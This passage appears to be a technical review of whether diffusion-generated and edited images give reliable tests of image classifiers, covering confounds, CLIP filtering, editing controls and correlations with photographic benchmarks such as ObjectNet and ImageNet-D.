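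Even generated images of ordinary scenes differ from photographs in ways that a neural network can detect. Odunlami and colleagues trained an almost perfect detector. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell photographs from the output of diffusion models, and most were over 98% accurate. As a control, they gave the classifiers two sets of images from the same generator, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing.

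You et al. also tried three text-to-image generators together with photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. The classifiers identified which of the four sources each picture came from with 76 to 93% accuracy, compared with 25% by guessing, using at most 10,000 training pictures per source.

These classifiers had trained on generated images, unlike the ones testers want to examine. A more relevant experiment used MAE, a network that had learned to represent images from unlabelled ImageNet photographs. You et al. left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, which then separated ImageNet photographs from generated images with 91.65% accuracy. A network that has learned only from photographs can therefore respond differently to generated images, but this doesn't show that it recognises the objects in them less well.

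The differences are mostly in fine detail. Classifiers struggled to tell the sources apart when You et al. kept only each image's overall shapes and gradual changes in brightness, but they did well with any band of finer detail.

Some of the difference comes from compression. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs with no diffusion step, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell only from 73.0% to about 70%, but for classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%.

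This may have little effect on a classifier that recognises objects mainly by their edges and parts, as ResNet-50 seemed to in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. It would probably do more harm to a classifier for dog breeds or types of fabric.

Gao and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the part of vision-language models that converts the image into a form the language model can use. In a version of LLaVA with a single-layer converter, photographs and twins differed by 6.41 points on AMBER's overall score. In a version with more layers, they differed by 4.35. Gao and colleagues attribute the larger difference to the simpler converter, which learned only from natural images. But the two versions also used different language models, so the converter may not be the cause.

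### Do newer generators close the gap?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100,000 pictures from each generator, then tested it on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator. The prompts contained only the category names. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of photographs scored 73.0% on the real photographs.

| Generator | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on its own generator's pictures |
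|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline on real photographs isn't perfectly steady. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2023, gave 30.5%, which is worse than its 2024 successor. But the overall trend is clearly downward, even though the generators' picture quality and ability to follow prompts have improved.

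Training and testing need different things from a set of pictures, so these results don't show that pictures from newer generators are worse for testing. Training pictures have to show most of the ways an object can look. If Qwen-Image always draws a teapot from the side on a bare table, a classifier trained on its pictures will probably not recognise a teapot seen from above in a crowded sink. A classifier trained on photographs has seen both, so it will easily recognise Qwen-Image's teapot, and the lack of variety will make the test too easy. Similarly, the 97.9% shows that Qwen-Image's pictures resemble one another, but it is weak evidence about photographs.

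Adamkiewicz and colleagues also gave generated images to a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, which is the comparison that matters for testing. The newer the generator, the more easily the model classified its images. More detailed prompts partly reduced the imbalance between this test and the reverse one.

In *BLEnD-Vis*, the newer generator brought Llama 3.2 Vision's score almost up to its score on photographs. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the newer pictures were easier in both studies. Making generated pictures easier narrows the gap with photographs while they are harder than photographs, and widens it once they are easier, as Imagen's cats and crayfish already were in 2022.

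A tester who uses a recent generator and a prompt that names only the object will therefore probably underestimate the failure rate on photographs. A classifier that fails on 1% of such pictures may fail on 10 or 20% of photographs. Using a bigger version of the same generator probably won't remove the traces either. You et al. found that classifiers could easily tell apart two diffusion models of similar quality but different design, yet struggled to separate the smallest and largest models of one design, even though their picture quality differs.

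Testers can make generated images harder to recognise by asking for cluttered scenes, distant objects or odd angles, but they must then decide how often each should appear, and the generator is more likely to get the picture wrong. Wiles and colleagues warn that mistakes become more likely when a prompt describes several objects in a complex arrangement.

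## How can a generated test blame the wrong cause?

A prompt names an object and perhaps a condition, and the generator fills in everything else. If it adds a detail that was rare in the classifier's training photographs, the classifier may fail because of that detail, and the tester will probably blame the condition in the prompt. Vendrow and colleagues found a clear case of this with pictures of plates.

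### Plates with no food on them

Vendrow and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet-trained classifier got only 2% of them right. This doesn't show that grass badly confuses the classifier, because Stable Diffusion's plates are almost always empty, even when the prompt doesn't mention grass, while ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. The researchers therefore generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's own and changed one thing at a time.

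| Generated images | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plates like ImageNet's, no condition | 90% |
| Plates like ImageNet's, in the grass | 75% |
| Plates like ImageNet's, but empty | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion's ordinary plates, in the grass | 2% |

Grass lowered the classifier's score by 15 points and removing the food lowered it by 84, so the missing food explains most of the 2% result. A tester who blamed the grass might add photographs of picnics to the training data, but the classifier would probably still fail on empty plates.

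Comparing the plates in the grass with plates that Stable Diffusion generated from a base prompt would have avoided this mistake but caused another. The classifier fails on nearly all of Stable Diffusion's plates, whatever the prompt adds, so its accuracy could not have dropped much further. Grass would have seemed harmless, even though it lowers accuracy by 15 points on a full plate.

Photographs from the web might not have exposed the mistake either. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, the plates in the results were almost all empty too. A tester who checked the 2% result against web photographs of plates in the grass could well have found the same failure and taken it as support for the wrong explanation. Any check that relies on web searches has this weakness, including the one by Wiles and colleagues, where the flies on flowers may have been a different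 kind of fly.

To confirm the cause, Vendrow and colleagues tested the classifier on their photographs of real plates, with and without food. They show a few of these photographs with the classifier's answers but report no accuracy or total, so the examples illustrate the failure without measuring how common it is. Still, an effect this large doesn't need many photographs. If the food made no difference and the classifier got 90% of plates right, it would miss three empty plates in a row only about one time in a thousand. Several photographs of one plate are weaker evidence, because that plate may be unusual.

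Whether the missing food is a distraction also depends on the tester's question. A tester studying how grass affects a classifier on pictures like ImageNet's should use the 75%. The 2% may be the better forecast for a robot that clears up after picnics, since it will encounter many empty plates.

### Matching the generator to the training photographs

Vendrow and colleagues call a method a "dataset interface" if it takes a dataset and a condition and returns images that look like the dataset's but show the condition. Taking photographs by hand, searching the web and prompting a generator all qualify, and each can introduce unrequested changes. For example, Stable Diffusion drew the wrong subspecies of wolf for one ImageNet class and the wrong style of columns on arch bridges.

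Their own version, called ImageNet\*, relies on a technique called Textual Inversion. A text-to-image model converts every word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Textual Inversion adds a new word and searches for the list of numbers that best describes a given set of pictures. For plates, the program takes ImageNet's training photographs of plates, adds random noise to them, and has the model estimate that noise from a prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the new word. It then adjusts the numbers for the new word to make the estimate more accurate, and leaves the rest of the model alone. In symbols, it looks for the v that minimises the average of

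‖ε − ε̂(x, t, v)‖²

where x is a photograph after t steps of noise, ε is the noise that the program added, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it.

After 3,000 rounds of adjustment, the new word can replace "plate" in any prompt, so a tester can ask for the ImageNet kind of plate on a beach or in the snow. Vendrow and colleagues made such a word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the learned words help on a random sample of 100 classes. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of Stable Diffusion's pictures when the prompt used the ordinary class name and 74% when it used the learned word. The gain for plates was far larger than this average, so plates are an extreme example. The learned words also made the generated pictures more similar to ImageNet's, but FID, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of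 images, fell only from 33.8 to 27.1.

Textual Inversion's training does not separate the plate from the table under it, so the word it learns for the plate may also describe some of the table. The generator might then draw a weaker version of an unusual setting, and the test would understate the harm the setting does.

Vendrow and colleagues had crowd workers check images from ImageNet\*, Bing, LAION-5B and ImageNet. Five workers judged each grid of 48 images, picking out those that contained a certain object or showed a certain condition. In all five conditions tested (night, blue, beach, snow and sketch), workers found the condition more often in ImageNet\*'s images than in Bing's, and the object more often too. LAION-5B's images showed the condition about as often as ImageNet\*'s, but more of them lacked the object.

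The workers judged only whether the object or the condition was there, so they would have accepted an empty plate as a plate. The study is good evidence that ImageNet\* has fewer invalid images than a web search, but it couldn't have detected the kind of change that caused the 2% result.

### What a CLIP filter throws away

Some of ImageNet\*'s pictures still lack the object or the condition, and Vendrow and colleagues remove these automatically with CLIP. For a plate in the grass, CLIP scores how well the picture matches "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", and any picture that scores too low on either is discarded. They set the minimum object score so that 20% of ImageNet's own test photographs of that class fall below it. They set the minimum condition score by eye, at a level where every picture they inspected showed the condition.

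By design, one fifth of ImageNet's real photographs would fail the object check, but only 7.4% of the pictures generated without a condition did. CLIP therefore matched the generated pictures to their class more easily than it matched the photographs. This fits evidence from Wiles and colleagues, among others, that generators tend to produce typical, clear examples.

The filter removed many more pictures when the prompt added a condition. It kept 80.3% of the pictures in the grass, 73.2% of those in the snow and 48.3% of those in the rain. When the prompt included a person as well as the object, it kept 29.9%. Vendrow and colleagues also left a class out of a condition's results if fewer than five of its pictures passed the filter.

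Filtering generated pictures for the right object and condition could change the measured drop in accuracy in either direction. The object check tends to keep pictures with easily recognised objects, which probably makes the test easier, while the condition check tends to keep pictures with obvious snow or rain, which probably makes it harder. Some filtering is still necessary, because a picture without the object counts as an error if nobody removes it.

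Dünkel and colleagues provide the best evidence on the size of these effects. They labelled generated pictures by hand, marking those that no longer showed their class, and compared the labels with a CLIP filter's decisions. The filter removed 90% of the pictures that had lost their class, but also 36% of those that still showed it. They also found that, as the condition grew stronger, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on the pictures that passed the CLIP filter than on those that people had approved. It fell much more on the unfiltered pictures.

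In a hypothetical test, a tester generates 1,000 pictures of an object in snow. The object is missing from 100 of them, and the classifier fails on 180 of the other 900, so the true failure rate is 20%. Without a filter, the tester counts 280 failures in 1,000, or 28%. A filter with the error rates that Dünkel and colleagues measured would keep 10 of the pictures without the object and 576 of those with it. If it happened to remove half of the 180 real failures, the tester would count 100 failures in 586, or 17%.

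The CLIP filter in that comparison used strict limits, chosen to remove at least 90% of the bad pictures, so it may have discarded more good pictures than Vendrow and colleagues' filter did. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on ImageNet\* itself.

Dünkel and colleagues built a better filter by adding two checks that compare each picture with the version of it without the condition. One uses CLIP and the other uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without any text. The filter discards a picture if it fails at least two of the four checks. It removed 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones, and the drop in accuracy on the remaining pictures was close to the drop on the hand-checked ones. They seem to have chosen the filter's cutoffs using the same pictures they tested it on, which would make it look a little better than it is. In a separate study, people judged that about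 1% of the images in the final benchmark didn't show their class.

### Editing a photograph

A tester can avoid many unrequested changes by starting from a photograph and editing one part of it. An ImageNet photograph of a plate already has the food, camera angle and lighting typical of ImageNet plates. Cut-and-paste tests also edit photographs, but a diffusion model can blend the new parts in more smoothly.

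Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals for *ImageNet-E*, each with a mask marking the animal's outline. To change the background, their program adds noise to the whole photograph, and a diffusion model removes it in 50 steps. At every step, the program puts the original animal back with a matching amount of noise, so only the surroundings change. It can also push each step towards a busier or plainer background, measuring busyness by the total strength of the image's patterns, from coarse to fine. To shrink, move or turn the animal, the program first removes it from the picture and fills the hole.

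A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.69% of the original photographs and 79.34% of the versions with busier backgrounds. Shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered its accuracy by 21.26 points. ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, lost 4.86 points when the background was busier and 9.47 when the animal was shrunk.

Li and colleagues checked realism only with automatic measures. Their images with swapped backgrounds were closer to ImageNet than the cut-and-paste images of ImageNet-9 were, with an FID of 15.57 against 34.99. Two programs that flag images unlike the training data scored the swapped images nearly the same as the originals. The swapped images could still contain changes that matter to a classifier, since FID compares whole collections and can miss a strange edge around a fox. Li and colleagues limited the set to animals partly because the diffusion model drew people badly.

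According to Vendrow and colleagues, D3S (Kattakinda, Levine and Feizi, 2022) pastes an object onto a background and then uses the result to guide Stable Diffusion. This should remove the ragged edges and mismatched light of an ordinary cut-and-paste image. But Stable Diffusion presumably redraws the object as well as the background, so the method may lose the main advantage of pasting, which is that the object stays the same.

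The program of Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, works from written descriptions and needs no mask:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption. It may be the main subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the kind of picture (a photograph becomes a painting, for example).
3. A program rejects the new caption if the change is too close in meaning to the correct label, so that a dog doesn't become a cat in a test of dogs.
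4. A diffusion model works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would produce it, and the program adjusts the model's inputs until it can reproduce the photograph closely.
5. The model generates the picture again with the new caption, reusing information about which parts of the image belonged to which words, so that the layout stays similar.
6. CLIP checks that the picture changed in the way the caption did, and the program drops the ones that fail.

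Prabhu and colleagues applied this to photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings. The edits lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. Background edits changed the networks' confidence in the correct label the most. In one case, ResNet-50 stopped recognising a dog sled after an edit changed the huskies pulling it to schnauzers.

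Fifteen people also rated 50 of the edited pictures. On average, they gave 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 4.5 for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They gave lower scores for whether the edit itself had worked, with 3.7 overall and 3.3 for backgrounds, where the program sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture. They rated only edited pictures, so it isn't clear how much higher untouched photographs would have scored.

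### Passing the photograph through unchanged

An edited picture differs from its photograph because of the edit and also because a generator has processed it. To separate these, a tester can pass the photograph through the generator without asking for any change. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on the photographs, B its accuracy on the photographs that went through unchanged, and C its accuracy on the edited ones. Then

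A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B is the harm done by the generator alone, and B − C is the harm the edit adds. Li and colleagues ran this control by adding noise to each photograph and then removing it without steering towards a busier or plainer background. Prabhu and colleagues ran it by reproducing each photograph with its original caption. The table uses the busier backgrounds for Li and colleagues and all types of edit for Prabhu and colleagues.

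| Study and model | Photographs | Passed through unchanged | Edited | Share of the drop due to the generator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 79.3% | 15% |
| Li and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 95.7% | 91.6% | 14% |
| Li and colleagues, CLIP | 80.0% | 75.1% | 64.7% | 32% |
| Prabhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Prabhu and colleagues, ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 0% |
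| Prabhu and colleagues, CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% | 4% |

Li and colleagues say that passing images through the generator without editing them has a negligible effect. That is fair for most of their networks, which lost between 0.7 and 2.1 points in this control. Their headline result, an average drop of 9.23 points on busier backgrounds, matches the average of seven of the networks. Those seven lost 1.3 points on average in the control, which leaves about 7.9 points for the edit. The effect is not negligible for CLIP, where the generator alone accounts for almost a third of the drop on busier backgrounds and more than 40% of the drop on plainer ones.

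Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP dropped 23.78 points on edited photographs, but they did not test it on photographs passed through the editing model without an edit. In Li and colleagues' version of that test, which used an older editing model, versions of CLIP lost about 3 to 6 points. If the newer model caused a similar loss, most of the 23.78-point drop would remain after subtracting it, but the loss could be larger or smaller.

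Regenerating photographs without editing them did almost no harm in Prabhu and colleagues' test, probably because their program adjusts the model's inputs for each photograph until the copy closely matches the original. Li and colleagues' program only adds random noise and removes it, which slightly changes the background.

However, a close copy is a weak control for a large edit. Compared with the originals, Prabhu and colleagues' copies had an FID of 13.6 and their edited pictures had an FID of 55.4. Some of the harm in the edited pictures could come from flaws that appear only when the model generates something new.

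They also made a second set of edits by replacing a random word in the caption with another plausible one. These pictures were about as far from the originals as the targeted edits were, with an FID of 51.6. The random edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 for the targeted edits, and CLIP's by 6.1 points, compared with 8.0. When a network had five guesses per picture, the random edits did more harm than the targeted ones to ResNet-50 and CLIP, but less to ViT-B and slightly less to ConvNeXt. A random edit can also add something confusing, so it isn't a neutral control, but the CLIP result suggests that the choice of edit mattered much less than editing itself. The comparison is also imprecise, because with 781 targeted edits each accuracy could be off by about three points in either direction.

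Some of the remaining drop may come from pictures that no longer show the object. For example, one edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a test of whether the classifier recognised a keyboard's space bar. The raters thought the original label was still plausible for 95% of the edited pictures. If the other 5% counted as failures, and ResNet-50 had been right on about 80% of the photographs behind them, they would account for about four points of its 5.8-point drop. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 pictures, but it shows that a small share of invalid images can account for much of a small drop.

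The generator also made changes that nobody requested. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", it changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. When "people" became "athletes", it also changed their apparent race. A tester who measured a drop after these edits would attribute it to the occupation, and the unchanged pass couldn't reveal the error because it doesn't change the caption. Comparing several edits to the same photograph might help if some changed the person's appearance but not the job.

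A similar problem affects one of Li and colleagues' less noticed results. They expected animals to be easier to recognise against plainer backgrounds, but ResNet-50 lost 7.30 points on these images, or about 5.3 after subtracting the loss from the unchanged pass. The plainer background may have removed useful surroundings, such as water around a fish, or pushing the generator towards plainness may have left traces that the unchanged pass doesn't leave. The size edits have no unchanged version. The closest substitute is the edit that makes the animal as large as possible, which uses the same steps and lowered ResNet-50's score by 2.71 points. A larger animal is probably easier to recognise, so the steps alone might lower the score by more than that.

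### Increasing a condition gradually

Most of these tests compare a picture that has the condition with one that doesn't, but Dünkel and colleagues increase the condition in small steps. They start from a generated picture instead of a photograph and use the learned words from Textual Inversion to keep it close to ImageNet.

Adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt can change the whole scene, even if the generator starts from the same noise. A red fox may end up in a different pose, and the pose might cause the error. Dünkel and colleagues avoid this with a small set of extra weights for the generator, called a LoRA adapter. They train one adapter for each pair of class and condition, so one adapter adds heavy snow to pictures of red foxes. If θ stands for the generator's own weights and θ′ for the adapter's, the generator uses θ + s·θ′. At s = 0 the picture stays as it was, and a larger s adds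 more snow. The program switches the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, while the generator is still settling the layout, so the fox mostly keeps its place and pose.

The experiment used 1,400 adapters, one for each combination of 100 classes and 14 conditions, and each took one to two hours to train. The conditions were six kinds of weather and eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo. Averaged over all the conditions, a ResNet-50 classified 91% of the images correctly at s = 0, 89% at s = 1, 80% at s = 2 and 72% at s = 2.5. Most of the drop came above s = 1, so a test at a single level could have shown a drop as small as 2 points or as large as 19.

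The gradual scale also helped show when the test itself was at fault. Errors increased slowly as the snow got heavier, but the networks suddenly misclassified many cartoon-style pictures at around s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have begun answering "comic book", an ImageNet category. That answer is hardly a mistake for a cartoon drawing of a fox. If they are right, the failures come from the labels and are weak evidence about whether the networks can recognise a fox.

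The filter may have affected this benchmark too, because three of the filter's four checks use CLIP. At s = 2.5, CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 87% to 81%, while a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet fell from 87% to 69%. On the edited photographs of Li and colleagues, which went through no CLIP filter, CLIP dropped by an average of 19.06 points and an ImageNet-trained network of the same design by 11.05. The two tests use very different conditions, and CLIP may really handle weather and drawings better than busy backgrounds. But if the filter discards the pictures that CLIP has the most trouble matching to a class, it will make CLIP look more reliable than it is.

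Dünkel and colleagues warn that their method doesn't remove every unrequested change. Each adapter learns whatever the generator associates with a class in a given condition, so an adapter that adds heavy snow to images of Siberian huskies might also add a harness or a sled.

They also compared their generated weather with real weather, using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs in ten categories labelled by condition. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs and tested it on generated pictures of the same categories. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to s = 1.5 and then fell, most of all in fog. At every level of s, it was more accurate on the generated pictures than on the OOD-CV photographs of the same weather.

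The classifier may do better on the generated bad weather than on OOD-CV's photographs because the generated weather is too easy. Dünkel and colleagues argue instead that OOD-CV's bad-weather photographs also differ from its training pictures in size, noise and image quality, so part of the drop has nothing to do with weather. Both explanations could be true, since photographs from the web can mislead a tester about the cause just as generated images can. A tester could check by giving the generated images the same size, noise and compression as the photographs and running the classifier again. If it still did better on them, the generated weather or the generated objects would be the likelier reason.

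## Do generated tests rank models and conditions as photographs do?

Dünkel and colleagues' classifier did better on generated fog and snow than on photographs of real fog and snow, so a tester who relied on the generated images would underestimate how often it fails. The same images might still show which of several classifiers performs best in fog, or whether fog hurts performance more than snow does.

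A test can have the wrong failure rates and the right order, or nearly the right rates and the wrong order. Here is an invented example with four classifiers and two generated tests:

| Classifier | Failure rate, photographs | Failure rate, test X | Failure rate, test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 9% | 22% |
| B | 24% | 8% | 25% |
| C | 22% | 7% | 21% |
| D | 20% | 6% | 24% |

Test X is off by 14 to 17 points but ranks the classifiers correctly. Test Y is never off by more than 4 points, but its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

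Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with the Pearson correlation across models,

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is classifier i's score on photographs, yᵢ is its score on generated images, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If all the points lie on a rising straight line, r is 1. If there is no straight-line relation, r is 0. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the classifiers' positions in the ranking. Test X has an r of 1 and test Y has −0.14.

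The correlation depends a lot on which models are compared. Adding a fifth classifier that fails on 80% of both kinds of image would raise test Y's correlation to 0.99, even though the test would still rank the first four in the wrong order. So a high correlation across a mix of very weak and very strong models is poor evidence that a test can tell two good ones apart.

### Do results on filtered images carry over?

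Researchers studied this question with simple filters before they had diffusion images. ImageNet-C applies 15 filters, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, to ImageNet's test photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions to see whether classifiers that stay accurate under such artificial changes also do well on unaltered photographs from a new source, such as ObjectNet.

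They first had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but the first has lost much less. Taori and colleagues define a classifier's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with the same standard score. They estimated β from 78 classifiers that had trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness.

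For those 78, ImageNet accuracy predicted ObjectNet accuracy with an r² of 0.95. A tester can therefore rank ordinary classifiers on ObjectNet by their ImageNet scores, without making new images. A generated test adds to the ranking only if it predicts better than the ImageNet scores do, or is right where they are wrong.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness on the new photographs weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied sets of photographs was the main exception to a general lack of progress, but it added only about 1 to 2 points of effective robustness on ordinary changes of dataset, and one network trained on 300 million images gained none.

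In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) replied that the answer depends on the shift. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet object names plus the word "blurry". According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which describes the same experiment, every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs.

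They also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. A ResNet-50 failed on 63.9% of them, and on 53.2% after training on photographs altered by AugMix, which combines simple image operations, and DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through an image-processing network with deliberately disturbed weights. Its failure rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was almost unchanged, at 7.9% before and 8.0% after. The gain therefore can't be a side effect of better ordinary accuracy, which was the main worry of Taori and colleagues. But many of the renditions are drawings or paintings, so this is weaker evidence about photographs than the blur result.

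Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on Google Street View photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and tested them on shopfronts in France. Failure rates roughly doubled, and no method of altering the training images helped much. They conclude that some methods help with changes in texture and fine detail but not with changes in geography. A diffusion model can draw a French shopfront, but a filter can't turn a Mexican shopfront into one. This gives some reason to hope that generated tests do better than filters on this kind of shift, though only photographs could confirm it.

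The choice of filters also matters. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on images altered by one filter and checked whether they became robust to another. They used the results to sort 40 filters into six groups, including blurs, changes of lighting and changes of colour. Across 21 models, the accuracy drops caused by two filters had an average correlation of 0.67 when the filters came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. How well a model copes with blur therefore barely predicts how well it copes with colour changes.

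Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of random test sets and compared the drops on them with the drops on five collections of real images. Sets of six filters had an average correlation of 0.668 with the real collections when the filters came from only two groups, and 0.716 when they came from all six. With 18 filters, three from each group, the correlation was 0.748. The established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had correlations of 0.702 and 0.650. The improvement is modest, and the established benchmarks did better on two of the five collections, clearly on ImageNetV2 and slightly on ObjectNet.

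When Laugros and colleagues let some groups supply many more filters than others, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. Nobody seems to have repeated this with diffusion images, but the same reasoning would apply to ImageNet-D. More than three quarters of its images vary the background, so it may measure one kind of robustness over and over.

### Filters against real weather

Weather allows a more direct check, because researchers can compare a snow filter with real snow. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, sky and so on. The models had all been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken from a car. The researchers applied 15 filters to Cityscapes photographs and compared the models' scores on the filtered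 images with their scores on ACDC, the Swiss photographs of fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score for each class is the area where the model's region and the true region overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover.

| Filter | Real photographs | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 filters, averaged | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
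| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow filter ranks models well, even though its pictures look quite unlike real snow to a person. The fog filter ranks them poorly, with an r of 0.349, which means it predicts about 12% of the variation in the scores on real fog. Surprisingly, the frost filter, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph, predicts those scores better than the fog filter. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness filter makes pictures lighter.

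These correlations use raw scores, with no correction for ordinary accuracy. A model that is better at segmentation overall will tend to score higher on both sets, which pushes all five correlations up. The 0.759 is therefore less impressive, and the 0.349 is more worrying because it is low despite this effect. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph distribution shifts because the filters are a reliable proxy. That may be fair for a general ranking, but a tester who picked a model for fog using the fog filter would choose badly.

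These results concern simple filters, not diffusion images. A diffusion model can make fog thicker with distance, so it might do better, or its fog might be unrealistic in some other way. With either kind of image, a good average can hide a condition where the ranking fails.

### ImageNet-D against ObjectNet

Zhang and colleagues published the scores of 14 models on ImageNet photographs, ObjectNet photographs and ImageNet-D, their set of generated images that four surrogate models all misclassified. ObjectNet is a photographic set that loosely matches ImageNet-D. The scores give the following rank correlations with ObjectNet. The ImageNet column is the baseline that a generated test has to beat, because it requires no generated images.

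| Models | ImageNet and ObjectNet | ImageNet-D and ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| 7 classifiers trained on ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| The same 7 and 3 versions of CLIP | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| All 14, including 4 vision-language models that answer in text | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The seven ImageNet-trained classifiers ranked in exactly the same order on ordinary ImageNet photographs as on ObjectNet. Their order on ImageNet-D's generated images matched ObjectNet's much less closely. ViT-L/16, for example, ranked third on ObjectNet and sixth on ImageNet-D. The correlation was 0.43, which would occur by chance about one time in three with only seven models.

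When CLIP is included, the generated images predict the ranking on ObjectNet far better than the ImageNet photographs do. The three versions of CLIP are no more accurate than the other classifiers on ImageNet, but they beat all of them on ObjectNet by at least 8 points. They also beat all of them on ImageNet-D. This is probably a real success, because three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP, which should have made the selected images especially hard for CLIP. The 0.91 for all 14 models is less informative, because the four models that answer in text had to choose between only two labels on ImageNet-D and would have ranked highest even by guessing.

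ImageNet-D therefore seems to detect a large difference between families of models but not to rank similar ones. The way its images were selected may partly explain this. Taori and colleagues found a related problem with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Classifiers less accurate than that ResNet-50 all scored close to chance on it, so their scores barely differed, while more accurate classifiers improved sharply. On ImageNet-D, the seven ImageNet-trained classifiers all scored between 8% and 13%. The unselected pool might have ranked them better, but Zhang and colleagues report only one model's accuracy on it.

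LLaVA-NeXT, a newer vision-language model, did worse than its predecessor LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, and also on the photographs in ImageNet and ObjectNet. The two models therefore rank in the same order on the generated images as on the photographs. Zhang and colleagues take the ImageNet-D result as a sign that their test set is unique, because LLaVA-NeXT does better than LLaVA-1.5 on a popular benchmark of multimodal questions, but the results on ImageNet and ObjectNet weaken that interpretation.

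### Does the test pick the right training method?

A developer may want to know which change in training makes a classifier more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each of four methods that researchers had developed partly to improve results on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.74 | 10.22% |
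| Stylized-ImageNet | 78.45 | 8.81% |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 8.75% |
| ANT (training on noise chosen to cause errors) | 76.74 | 10.09% |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 9.37% |

All four methods helped on ImageNet-C, and none helped on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C don't accurately represent real robustness in their setting. The table alone can't show this, because both tests use artificial images and either could be the misleading one.

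Results on photographs offer some support for ImageNet-D. Taori and colleagues found that the notable exceptions to the usual trend on ObjectNet were models trained on much more data, not models trained with special ways of altering images. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a ConvNeXt did better on ImageNet-D after first training on a larger version of ImageNet. More training data therefore seems to help on both test sets. However, DeepAugment does help on blurry photographs and artistic renditions, and a developer who had only ImageNet-D would have discarded it.

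Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 further, either on more ImageNet photographs or on generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
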